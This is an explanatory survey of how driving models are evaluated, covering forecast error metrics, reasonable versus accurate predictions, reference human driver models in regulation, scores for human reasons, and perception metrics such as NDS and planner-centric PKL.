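# Measuring whether driving models behave as people expect

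## What driving models predict, and when a wrong prediction is still reasonable

A driving model is a neural network that does part or all of the driving. It takes in camera images, often together with data from radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), and produces output a car can use, such as a list of nearby objects or a path to follow. Engineers train the network on large collections of recorded driving instead of writing the rules by hand, and they mostly grade it by how closely its output matches the recording. This grading does not measure whether the output makes sense to people such as the driver behind or the employee whose job is to take over when the model fails. Alignment with expectations is the degree to which a model's outputs, including its errors, match what a specified group of people expects.

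### Three tasks, or one network

Engineers have traditionally divided driving into three tasks. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the scene, such as a pedestrian at the kerb, a parked van and the edges of the lane. Forecasting predicts where other road users will go over the next few seconds. Planning proposes positions and speeds for the car over the same period, and a controller converts this plan into steering and braking. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) describes the forecasts as constraints on the planner, which has to find a safe path around the predicted movements. This one-way sequence from perception to planning is a simplification, as Yao acknowledges. The car's plan also changes what other road users do, and a planner that ignores this tends to drive too cautiously.

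An end-to-end driving model is a single trained system that turns sensor data into driving output. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2019), in *Learning Accurate, Comfortable and Human-like Driving*, trained one that predicted a steering angle and a speed from video and map data. Newer models usually propose a path instead, which engineers can check for collisions before the car follows it. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that many end-to-end systems keep object detection and forecasting as internal steps and train them together with the planner. Some systems expose the detections and forecasts as well as the path, while others expose only the path, so what can be measured depends on the design.

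### The recording as the correct answer

To grade a forecast, evaluators need to know what happened next, which recorded data already contains. Argoverse 2, one of the large public datasets that Yao describes, holds about 250,000 traffic scenes of 11 seconds each, with the position of every tracked road user ten times a second. The model receives the first five seconds of a scene and predicts the remaining six. Evaluators then compare its 60 predicted positions with the recorded path, meaning what the road user did in the data. For planning, the recorded path is that of the human who drove the recording car. For perception, the recordings don't include the correct answer, so people draw boxes around the objects in the images, and evaluators compare the model's output with those labels.

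The recorded path is a weaker standard than it looks. Sensors and tracking software introduce noise, so some recorded movements are physically implausible. A more serious problem for planning, which Guan and colleagues stress, is that a recorded path is one driver's choice on one occasion. Another driver might have waited, or passed with more room, and driven just as well. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, contrast driving with handwriting recognition. A person can confidently say that a network misread a digit, but not that a single steering angle is wrong, because no unique correct angle exists. They therefore count a misbehaviour only when the network's outputs lead the whole car to violate a requirement, for example by leaving the road.

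That definition assumes that the model's output moves the car, which isn't true in every test. An open-loop test runs on recorded data, so the model's output does not change what happens next. Suppose a model steers ten centimetres too far left every second. In an open-loop test, each new frame puts the car back where the human driver had it, and the error stays at ten centimetres. In a closed-loop test, in simulation or on the road, the car goes where the model steers it. After ten seconds it is a metre off course, and its cameras show a view that may be rare in the training data.

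Some benchmarks use a mixed design. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a simulator generates new images for the car as it moves, while the other road users replay their recorded movements. This keeps the traffic realistic, but the other road users don't react to the car. If the car stops to let a pedestrian cross, for example, she keeps waiting as she did in the recording.

Guan and colleagues give several reasons why open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank models differently. Open-loop tests only put the model in situations that a human driver got into, and they often penalise valid alternatives to what the driver did. A model can also score well on them by relying on its own car's current speed and heading while making little use of the cameras. Closed-loop results depend on how faithful the simulator is.

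### Average displacement error

The commonest accuracy score for forecasts and planned paths is the average displacement error, or ADE, the mean distance between the predicted path and the recorded path:

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert \hat{y}_t - y_t \right\rVert_2$$

Here $T$ is the number of future time steps, $\hat{y}_t$ is the predicted position at step $t$, $y_t$ is the recorded position, and the double bars denote straight-line distance. A score of zero means a perfect match.

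A single forecast sits badly with how people anticipate traffic. Yao observes that a driver nearing a junction keeps several futures in mind: the car in front may yield, push on or turn. A model that has to commit to one path may settle on something in between, which no driver would take. Many benchmarks therefore allow $K$ forecasts and score only the closest:

$$\mathrm{minADE}_K = \min_{k \in \{1,\dots,K\}} \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert \hat{y}_t^{(k)} - y_t \right\rVert_2$$

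The superscript $(k)$ marks the $k$-th forecast. When there are several road users, evaluators take the minimum for each one separately and then average these minimums. The common choices are $K=1$, which reduces the formula to plain ADE, and $K=6$. If a model produces more than $K$ forecasts, evaluators use only the $K$ with the highest predicted probabilities.

Scoring a model only on its best forecast is lenient. If one of six forecasts for a pedestrian matches the recording and the other five have her walking through a parked van, the error is still zero, even though a planner has to work with all six.

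### Reasonable outputs

A reasonable output is one that an informed human observer, given only what could be known at that moment, would accept as sensible. *PSI* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of pedestrian encounters, recruited 74 people to judge 196 short videos filmed from cars. All held US driving licences, which is one workable meaning of "informed". Each video paused at the first frame in which the pedestrian became visible. The observer judged from the preceding footage whether the pedestrian intended to cross in front of the car, gave reasons, and then continued frame by frame. Observers therefore based their first judgement only on what could be known at that moment, without having seen the ending.

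"Accept" is deliberately weaker than "predict". An observer who expects a pedestrian to wait can still accept a forecast that the pedestrian will cross, so several incompatible outputs may be reasonable at once. Between 9 and 24 people judged each video, and they sometimes split into two or three groups. Researchers must also choose which observers to ask, and whether to ask them what road users will do or what road users should do.

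*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) points out that no action is absolutely safe. For example, a car surrounded by others on a motorway could be hit if one of them swerved. A driver who guarded against the extreme worst case could not drive at all. Tort law instead requires drivers to take reasonable care, which they do by making reasonable assumptions about others, some of which turn out to be false.

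A pedestrian standing at a kerb is a good test of the definition, because the scene often does not show whether she will cross. *Context Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction using Factored Latent-Dynamic Conditional Random Fields* (2019) distinguishes pedestrians who keep standing from those who start to cross, and both begin with no sideways movement. Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024), in *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, tested four models on a dataset in which human observers had judged whether pedestrians wanted to cross, and found standing pedestrians harder to predict than walking ones. Among test samples with a standing pedestrian, the observers' averaged answers fell in the "wants to cross" range about 74% of the time. In the samples for predicting actions, only about 18% of standing pedestrians went on to cross in front of the car. The gap shows that a reasonable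 judgement about a pedestrian can be far from what she does in the next three seconds, but it is not an error rate, because the two sets of samples differ and someone who wants to cross somewhere may still wait.

In one such scene, a woman stands at the kerb with her back to the road, talking to a friend. No crossing is nearby, and nothing suggests that she is about to move. One model forecasts that she will stay where she is, and another that she will turn and walk into the road at 1.5 metres per second. She then either stays, or the wind takes a letter out of her hand and she walks into the road after it at that speed. Two forecasts and two outcomes give four cases. The errors below are calculated from positions one, two and three seconds ahead, when the two paths are 1.5, 3 and 4.5 metres apart.

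| Case | Forecast | What she does | ADE | Would an informed observer accept the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and reasonable | Stays | Stays | 0 m | Yes |
| Wrong but reasonable | Stays | Walks out | 3 m | Yes |
| Right by luck but unreasonable | Walks out | Walks out | 0 m | No |
| Wrong and unreasonable | Walks out | Stays | 3 m | No |

The two wrong cases have the same error, as do the two right ones, because ADE measures how closely the forecast matched the outcome and doesn't account for what anyone could have known beforehand.

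Averaging a model's error over thousands of scenes evens out luck enough to reveal common mistakes, but rare ones barely change the average. A model that kept predicting that motionless pedestrians would walk into the road would usually be wrong, and its average error would be noticeably higher. If it made this absurd prediction only once in a thousand scenes, adding 3 metres of error each time, its mean error would rise by just 3 millimetres. It might then score better than a sound model that is a centimetre less precise in every scene.

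Planned paths raise the same problem. Suppose the human driver in the recording held a steady speed past the woman. A plan that brakes gently at one metre per second squared falls behind the recorded path by 0.5, 2 and 4.5 metres, giving an ADE of about 2.3 metres. A plan that matches the recorded speed but drifts towards the kerb by 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1 metres has an ADE of only 0.7 metres, yet most people would rather be standing near the car that brakes. In perception, many drivers would share a model's error of labelling a shop mannequin as a person at dusk, but missing a person in plain daylight is hard to excuse. A simple count treats each as one mistake.

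In language research, *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align* (2020) compared the parts of a text that influenced a model's decision with the parts people cited in their explanations. More accurate models did not necessarily match people better, and the paper suggests treating accuracy and alignment with human expectations as independent dimensions. That study examined the reasons behind a decision, while the four cases concern the decision itself. Judging a driving model's output alone will not reveal whether it used a shortcut to produce an acceptable path.

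### Whether expectations are a safety matter

The case for treating alignment with expectations as a safety goal is that other road users make predictions too. A pedestrian at the kerb decides whether to step out partly by predicting what the car will do. Hecker and colleagues argued in 2019 that people find it hard to predict cars that behave unlike human-driven ones, and that this can cause accidents. They claimed only that people can deal with human-like driving more easily, not that it is better in itself. *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow* (2025) extends the point to cyclists and pedestrians.

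In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman imagines a robotaxi (a driverless taxi) that brakes harder than people do. Drivers used to human braking keep rear-ending it. None of the crashes is legally the robotaxi's fault, but its passengers still get hurt. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a somewhat similar incident, in which a robotaxi stopped in a freeway lane and a car steering around it hit a pickup truck.

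A second reason is that a supervisor who must take over from a model is more likely to be ready for a reasonable error. Supervisors cannot watch everything with equal care, so they concentrate on places where trouble seems likely, such as a foggy road or a badly marked junction. Wrong but reasonable outputs tend to occur in those places. An unreasonable error on an empty, sunlit street catches the supervisor unprepared, and Stocco and Calzana treat early warning as a precondition of any safe handover. Supervisors can also be mistaken about why a car acts as it does. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) tries to reduce this problem by showing them explanations.

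A simple opposing view is that only crash outcomes matter. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* treats human drivers as the control group and asks whether driverless cars are safer. The industry calls this standard positive risk balance, meaning less harm overall than human drivers cause. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) gives a scholarly version of this view, arguing that an unbiased estimate of the overall crash rate is necessary to justify the technology's net benefit to society. Even Koopman, a persistent critic of the industry, would choose fatalities per mile if he could have only one number.

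A good argument for this view is that if an odd-looking manoeuvre saves lives, training it away to please onlookers leads to more deaths. People's expectations also include bad habits. Many drivers roll through stop signs, but when one manufacturer programmed its cars to do so at up to 5.6 miles per hour, it led to a safety recall. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) lists this recall among its examples.

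Koopman and Widen nonetheless reject positive risk balance as a sole criterion. A fair human baseline is hard to establish, and some harms involve no crash. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, which delayed and distracted crews, though none definitively injured anyone. An engineer choosing between two versions of a model this week also cannot wait for fatality data. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Koopman estimates that the robotaxi company Waymo must drive a billion miles before anyone knows its fatality rate.

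None of this establishes that better-aligned models crash less. If surprising behaviour does cause crashes, the crash rate already includes them, and alignment is useful as an early indicator to the extent that it tracks them. The remaining dispute is about surprising behaviour by models with an excellent overall safety record. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman takes the extreme case of robotaxis a thousand times safer than people, which reduce 40,000 deaths to 40, but with every remaining death caused by something horrific that no human driver would have done. Someone who counts only outcomes would accept that trade. Koopman allows that one might make that case, but expects people to ask whether they themselves would have avoided each crash, and to judge with a good deal of hindsight.

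## Choosing whose expectations to measure against

Researchers must first decide whom to ask, and whether to ask what drivers will do or what they should do. These choices can reverse the conclusion about whether a model behaves as expected. A car that stops fully at an empty junction does what traffic law requires, but it may startle the driver behind, who has watched other cars roll through for years.

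### Will, should and could

*Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò et al., 2025) defines good driving, which it calls Drivership, as driving that matches what society expects of road users. Four of the seven main authors work for Waymo, so the company is helping to write a standard for judging its own cars. The paper takes two kinds of expectation from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. An empirical expectation is a belief, usually based on experience, that people will behave in a certain way, and a normative expectation is a belief that they should. Most people know that some drivers speed and also think that drivers should keep to a safe speed. The two beliefs almost coincide for infant car seats, since 98.8% of American children under one were in a car seat in a 2021 survey.

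The paper also includes furtherance expectations, which are beliefs about what road users could do to improve the traffic system beyond its present norms. For example, after a minor collision on a freeway, one might empirically expect the other driver to flee and the driver who was hit to stay in the lane. The normative expectation may be that both pull onto the shoulder. Some researchers and police forces would prefer both cars to leave at the next exit, if they still run, because stopped cars on a freeway cause congestion and further crashes. A robotaxi that pulls onto the shoulder therefore meets the normative expectation but not the empirical or furtherance ones.

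Campaigners often expect driving models to improve on human driving. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) reports an insurance institute's finding that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, but still calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard.

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues base Drivership on normative expectations, but only those a vehicle can meet. They use stopping distance from 60 miles per hour as an example. The average passenger vehicle needed 132 feet in 2021, and a sports car later set a record of 86. Expecting a car to stop in 75 feet is therefore unfeasible, while a car that took 175 feet would fall below what people are entitled to expect. They give 125 feet as a fair expectation, which the average car of 2021 would have missed, so someone has to choose the threshold even for a physical quantity. They suggest looking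 for normative expectations in sources such as traffic law, driver training and interviews, and say that no single source is enough to determine them.

### Passengers, safety drivers, other road users and regulators

Suppose an automated car is following a slow cyclist on a road where the markings forbid overtaking. The passenger wants to make progress without being jolted. The safety driver, an employee who sits at the wheel ready to take over, needs to predict whether the car is about to pull out. That prediction is an empirical expectation about one version of one driving model, built up over hours of watching it, and a software update can make it obsolete. The cyclist wants room, and an oncoming driver assumes that the car will stay in its lane. Both can judge the car only by its visible movements, and most of their experience is of human drivers. A regulator expects the car to obey the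 markings.

These groups overlap, because the same person may drive, walk and cycle in one week. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues see this as a reason to look for shared norms, and they borrow the philosopher John Rawls's test of asking what rules people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. The test suits questions of fairness, but it is less useful for the safety driver, whose difficulty is predicting what the car will do rather than agreeing on how it should behave toward others.

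Fraade-Blanar and colleagues describe a measure of how much a car surprises other road users. One version compares what the car does with what an observer would have predicted. Another tracks how much each new movement changes the observer's beliefs about what the car will do next. Either could flag a sudden lane change that broke no rule and hit nobody. However, a low surprise score is weak evidence that the passenger was comfortable or that the manoeuvre was legal.

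### What the law asks for

Regulators' expectations are the easiest to find because they are in writing. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to frame its safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway. It dates from 2021 and was the first global regulation for approving automated driving systems, according to the European Commission's *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*. The regulation's 2023 text sets the minimum expected performance at the level where "a competent and careful human driver could minimize the risks".

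Neither text uses the average driver as its standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The two adjectives also set different requirements. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "careful" as noticing risk in time and "competent" as driving skill, which shows best in critical situations. According to the paper, a driver can be too careful, to the point where the car hardly gets anywhere.

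California's wording is more about following rules than driving skill. As Fraade-Blanar and colleagues quote it, a manufacturer must certify that its cars are designed to comply with the vehicle code, except where breaking it is necessary for safety. The exception makes the expectation more sensible but also harder to score, because someone has to judge whether breaking the rule was necessary.

### Two reference drivers in UN Regulation 157

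A reference driver turns the phrase "competent and careful" into a formal model of how a competent human would respond, which engineers can put through the same simulated emergency as the automated car. Regulation 157 includes two such models as guidance for separating crashes that a good driver would prevent from those that nobody could. They cover three motorway situations, including the cut-in, where a car from the next lane moves into the gap ahead. Both models can brake but not steer.

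*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) describes how the careful and competent driver model uses fixed thresholds to handle a cut-in. The model does not respond to a neighbouring car until that car is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its own lane. It then allows 0.4 seconds for perceiving the risk and another 0.75 seconds before braking can begin. It brakes only if the cars would collide within two seconds at their current speeds along the road, and it brakes hard, at 7.6 metres per second squared.

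The weakness is that the delay stays the same however fast the other car moves sideways. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If it drifts across at 0.3 metres per second, it is about 0.7 metres off centre when the model can first brake, and still inside its lane. If it cuts in at one metre per second, it is about 1.5 metres off centre by then, and well over the line.

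The fuzzy safety model replaces thresholds with degrees of danger. It projects both cars' movements and calculates two scores between 0 and 1, one for insufficiently defensive driving and one for an imminent crash. While the crash score is zero, braking rises in proportion to the other score, up to a comfortable 4 metres per second squared. Once the crash score rises above zero, braking can reach 6 metres per second squared.

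Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes from an American study that had recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in their own cars. In every case a car had cut in abruptly and the volunteer had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed each event, removed the volunteer's braking and kept the car at a constant speed until the reference driver model started to brake.

| | Careful and competent driver model | Fuzzy safety model |
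|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Typical timing against the human | Later in 27 of 34 | Earlier in 28 of 38 |
| Median difference | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

Without any reaction, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. The careful and competent driver model failed in three of those 24. In all three, the other car was moving sideways relatively fast. The fuzzy safety model braked more than two seconds before the human in five events, and once reacted to a car two lanes away.

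The sample is somewhat unfair to a model that reacts slowly, because the driver in a near-crash has, by definition, avoided the crash. The researchers also left out distracted drivers and those who steered away. But nobody had established that the remaining volunteers were especially careful, so the three crashes count more heavily against a model named for careful drivers. A regulator who relied on that model could excuse an automated car for a crash that an ordinary attentive driver would have avoided. The fuzzy safety model could do the opposite and label a crash preventable when no human would have braked early enough. A regulator might welcome the stricter test, but could no longer describe it as the performance of a human driver.

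### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict) model represents an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. It replaces the fixed delay with a response time that depends on how the situation unfolds. Response time is measured from the moment events depart from what a driver would have expected, and it is shorter when the danger escalates faster. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, describe an always-attentive driver of this kind as one who does not exist in the human population. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues accordingly class NIEON as a normative benchmark. An empirical benchmark would include distracted and drunk drivers.

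Scanlon and colleagues, all at Waymo, ran NIEON and the company's driving system through reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. In 16 of them, the system had to respond urgently to someone else's sudden action. It prevented 12 of the 16 collisions, and NIEON prevented 10. The system reduced the risk of serious injury by an estimated 93%, and NIEON by an estimated 84%. With only 16 cases, a difference of two collisions is weak evidence that the system is better, though it also reduced injury risk more than NIEON did in every case.

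The comparison deliberately gives NIEON the same behaviour as the automated car, including its speed, up to the moment of conflict. This isolates the quality of the emergency response, but it does not test whether the car should have been going more slowly.

A collision in Santa Monica shows why that matters. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old pupil crossing the road in a school zone, according to a preliminary account by US transport investigators, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports that the child ran out from behind a double-parked car and that police had no reports of injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, and that by its modelling a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14. Koopman replied that a careful driver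 would have slowed down beforehand amid the chaos of school drop-off, or taken another route. Both statements can be true, because Waymo compared how the car and a human would react when already travelling at 17 miles per hour, while Koopman objected to the car travelling at that speed.

### A reference driver with human limits

In June 2026, researchers from TU Delft and Waymo published a broader model in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026). The model builds on a theory from neuroscience that people act to keep surprise low over time. Waymo calls its version ReD, for Reference Driver, and says it uses the model as its benchmark of a careful, competent human (Waymo, 2026).

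In each cycle, the simulated driver first judges the distance and speed of the car ahead from how large that car appears and how fast it grows in view, so it misses small speed changes far away. It then imagines many possible movements by the other car, giving more weight to those that obey traffic norms. If its current plan fits these imagined futures badly, a measure of surprise builds up. When the total passes a threshold, the driver looks for a new plan, weighing collision risk against braking harshly, leaving the lane and losing speed. It considers only a limited number of options, as a person in a hurry would.

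In one simulation, two cars were travelling at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds apart, when the front car braked. The simulated driver behind took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise to respond, and 0.2 to move a foot between pedals. This total response time of 1.4 seconds depends on the situation, whereas the UN's careful and competent driver model would have used a fixed delay.

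Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two situations, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car entering the driver's lane. They then tested it without further tuning on a third, in which a car turns right at a red light without giving way. Its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator. When an oncoming car headed straight at them at a shallow angle, most human participants collided with it, and the model did too in 82% of runs. Letting the model evaluate ten times as many plans reduced its collision rate to 52%.

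The effects of removing the preference for norm-abiding predictions are especially relevant to the choice between "will" and "should". At the red light, the altered driver no longer assumed that the other car would give way, so it reacted sooner and avoided nearly every crash. But in ordinary traffic it became unrealistically timid, because it had to prepare for anything the other cars could physically do. People can drive at a normal pace because they expect others to follow the rules, and the same expectation makes them slower to react when someone doesn't.

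A benchmark that reproduces human failures accurately describes what attentive people can do. That does not mean a regulator should excuse an automated car for every crash that the model also fails to avoid, particularly when a computer can weigh more plans than a person can. The evidence is also narrow. All three situations involve one other vehicle, which never reacts to the driver. The researchers coded the relevant norms separately for each situation and used assumptions from English-speaking countries. They also note that the model cannot represent how people perceive sideways movement, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Waymo says that ReD can also show how a driver avoids getting into a conflict, the gap that the Santa Monica dispute exposed, but all three tests start with another driver's sudden mistake.

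### Scoring a path by the reasons it respects

Most driving is uneventful, and an emergency benchmark is of little use for judging a car that sits behind a cyclist for five minutes. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring a planned path by how well it serves the reasons of everyone it affects. The proposal starts from meaningful human control, a principle with two conditions. The score addresses only the first, tracking, which requires the system's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the relevant people. The second, tracing, requires that some informed person can be held responsible for that behaviour.

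Each reason becomes a function that gives a value between 0 and 1 at every moment along the path. Averaging over the path gives one number per reason. A person may have several reasons with different weights, but in the worked scenario each has one, and the total score of a path $T$ is

$$S(T) = B(w)\sum_{i} w_i\,F_i(T)$$

where $F_i(T)$ is the average for person $i$, $w_i$ is the weight given to that person, and $B(w)$ is a balance factor that equals 1 when all weights are equal and 0 when anyone's weight is zero.

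The scenario is based on a real case in which Tesla's driving software stayed behind a cyclist where overtaking was illegal. In the simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. A policymaker cares about lane rules, the driver about delay, and the cyclist about space and not being followed for long. Each function stays at 1 until its input exceeds a tolerance, then decays exponentially at a rate of 0.2. The examples in the last column apply these functions with distances in metres and times in seconds.

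| Person | What lowers the value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | Distance over the line | 1 m over gives 0.82 |
| Driver | Time stuck behind the cyclist beyond the driver's patience | 10 s too long gives 0.14 |
| Cyclist | Passing too close, and following too long | 0.5 m too close gives 0.90 |

Suryana and colleagues compared four paths. In three, the vehicle overtook the cyclist with a small, medium or large gap, and in the fourth it stayed behind. With equal weights, the overtake with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Giving the cyclist more weight favoured the largest gap, and giving the policymaker more weight favoured staying behind. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change which path scored highest.

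The equal-weights result is hard to read as a finding about human reasons, because many observers would reject squeezing past a cyclist on an empty road when there was space to pull out further. Judging by the table, this path seems to have won because half a metre of missing clearance lowers the cyclist's value at that moment by a tenth, while ten seconds of extra waiting removes most of the driver's. Being followed also lowers the cyclist's value, so staying behind is worse for two of the three people. The balance factor cannot correct this because it depends only on the weights, so for a given set of weights it multiplies every path's score by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged.

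The researchers chose the functions and weights themselves, and say that future studies should check whether people feel that a car is tracking their reasons. They also point out that a police officer may treat even a slight crossing of the line as fully illegal. The method's advantage is that it makes these disagreements visible, whereas a single rating of the whole manoeuvre would hide them. Someone who thinks a close pass should lower the cyclist's score far more can change one constant and see which path then scores best.

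### Copying people's bad habits

A measure that rewards a model for matching people may also reward bad habits such as rolling through stop signs. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) raises the same objection to training cars by imitation.

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues argue that the benchmark should be normative. Widespread violations show what drivers do, but the researchers consider them a weak standard for what a car may do. They also reject hard-coding every rule, since a driver sometimes has to break one in an emergency or because a police officer says so. They cite a Montreal survey in which only 0.6% of cyclists consistently followed traffic law, and one of the most common reasons for breaking it was that doing so was the safest option.

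The answer works better for drunk driving, which plenty of people expect and hardly anyone defends, than for rolling stops. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues restrict Drivership to norms that a majority of the target population follows. In a city where most drivers roll through stop signs, a full stop might not qualify, so the definition could let in the habit it was meant to exclude. For speeding, however, they tie the norm to the posted limit even though many drivers exceed it. An evaluator who wants to exclude rolling stops therefore has to say that the law decides, rather than rely on a poll of drivers or on raters who roll through stop signs themselves.

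Empirical expectations still matter to the driver following the car. Scanlon and colleagues observe that the drivers who are best at not causing conflicts behave as other road users expect.

One option is to score each expectation separately instead of blending them into a single score. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose separate requirements, each with its own test situations and pass mark. Once a model imitates people well enough in routine driving, closer imitation doesn't improve its result and can't compensate for failing at a stop sign or a rare hazard. They acknowledge that choosing requirements that capture what people want remains an open problem. For the stop sign, one requirement could be that the wheels stop turning and another, compatible with the first, that the car brakes early and gently enough for the driver behind to anticipate the stop.

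## Grading perception errors by their consequences and by whether people share them

Whether a car brakes in time for a pedestrian depends first on its detector, the part of the driving model that reports the objects around the car, usually as boxes with a class, position, size, heading and speed. Counting the detector's errors against human-drawn labels is easy, but judging how bad each one is is harder. Some methods grade an error by how much it changes what the car does, and others by whether people make the same error.

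### Average precision and the nuScenes detection score

Evaluators first match the detector's boxes to the labelled ones. Precision is the share of detections that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Each detection has a confidence value, and discarding detections below a threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve produced by varying that threshold. The mean AP over all object classes is called mAP.

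Many benchmarks count a match only when two boxes overlap enough. *nuScenes* (2019), which introduced a widely used dataset of 1,000 driving scenes, measures the distance between the boxes' centres instead. A pedestrian's box is so small that a slight position error can leave no overlap at all. The benchmark calculates AP with matching distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and averages the results. It then combines mAP with five measures of how accurate the matched boxes are, to give the nuScenes detection score (NDS):

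$$\mathrm{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\left[5\,\mathrm{mAP} + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\bigl(1-\min(1, e_i)\bigr)\right]$$

The errors $e_i$ cover position, size, heading, velocity and attributes such as whether a person is sitting or standing. The best detector in the 2019 challenge, Megvii, had an mAP of 0.528 and errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.38, 0.25 and 0.14, in that order. The bracketed sum is therefore 2.64 + 3.68 = 6.32, and the score is about 0.63.

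Researchers still use NDS. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) restates the protocol, which leaves out labelled objects that neither lidar nor radar picked up, so missing a person who appears only in the camera images does not lower a detector's score.

The formula for recall does not take into account where the self-driving car is going. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a parked car 50 metres away in an adjacent lane. Missing it lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. If the test data contain 1,000 cars and 1,000 pedestrians, missing the parked car lowers recall for cars by a tenth of a percentage point, and missing a pedestrian in front of the bumper lowers recall for pedestrians by the same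 amount.

### Scoring an error by how it changes the plan

In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) use a planner to work out which perception errors matter. Their planner is a neural network that predicts where a human driver would go. Its input is a view from above that combines a map of crossings, walkways and car parks with the boxes of nearby objects over the past two seconds. It outputs the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre square of ground at each quarter-second for roughly the next four seconds. They trained it on 1.2 million recorded car paths from nuScenes.

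To grade a detector, they run this planner twice on the same scene, once with the labelled objects and once with the detected ones. The result is two probability distributions for each future moment $t$, $P_t$ from the true objects and $Q_t$ from the detections. The score uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

$$\mathrm{PKL} = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t \,\Vert\, Q_t) = \sum_t \sum_x P_t(x)\,\ln\frac{P_t(x)}{Q_t(x)}$$

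Here $x$ runs over the squares of ground. A perfect detector scores zero, and higher scores are worse.

In a simplified case, the car has two possible positions at one future moment, one if it stops and one if it drives on. With a pedestrian ahead and the true objects as input, the planner gives stopping a probability of 0.9. If the detector misses her, that probability drops to 0.1, and the divergence is $0.9\ln 9 + 0.1\ln\tfrac{1}{9}$, or about 1.76. In another scene, the road is clear and the detector misses a distant parked car, which raises the probability of driving on from 0.90 to 0.92. The divergence is then about 0.003. The detector misses one object in each scene, but the scores differ by a factor of several hundred.

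Philion and colleagues checked that real scenes give the same pattern. They deleted five vehicles per scene, choosing nearer or faster ones in successive trials. NDS hardly changed, while PKL worsened when the missing vehicles were closer or faster. Megvii's worst moment by PKL came when it detected a phantom object right in front of the car, which made the truck ahead appear to be reversing. At its best moment, it detected several phantom pedestrians, but the car was waiting at a light and they didn't change the plan. The researchers acknowledge that a robotaxi looking for its passenger would need to detect people on the pavement accurately. PKL covers only consequences within the next few seconds of driving, and it assumes that other road users don't react during that time.

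### What the crowdworkers judged

Philion and colleagues also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which errors looked more dangerous. Each question showed two short animations of the same scene with different random errors. Objects were slightly out of place, each had a 5% chance of disappearing, and every frame contained one object that wasn't really there. The workers gave 730 responses on 75 scenes, and 79% agreed with PKL rather than NDS.

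The researchers chose scenes and errors on which the two scores disagreed. This is an efficient way to find out which score people agree with more often when the two differ, but it does not show that PKL matches human judgement 79% of the time overall. If the scores rank nine pairs out of ten the same way, people might reject both rankings in many of those pairs, and the survey would miss this because it left them out.

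Two details weaken the comparison further. NDS describes a whole dataset, so the version that lost was an approximation the researchers built for two-second clips. Some workers also misunderstood the task. One commented that the car "runs into an object", apparently mistaking a detection error for a crash. Even so, such a large majority suggests that people care where an error occurs, which NDS does not measure. However, the workers were judging danger, and were not asked whether they could imagine making the same mistake.

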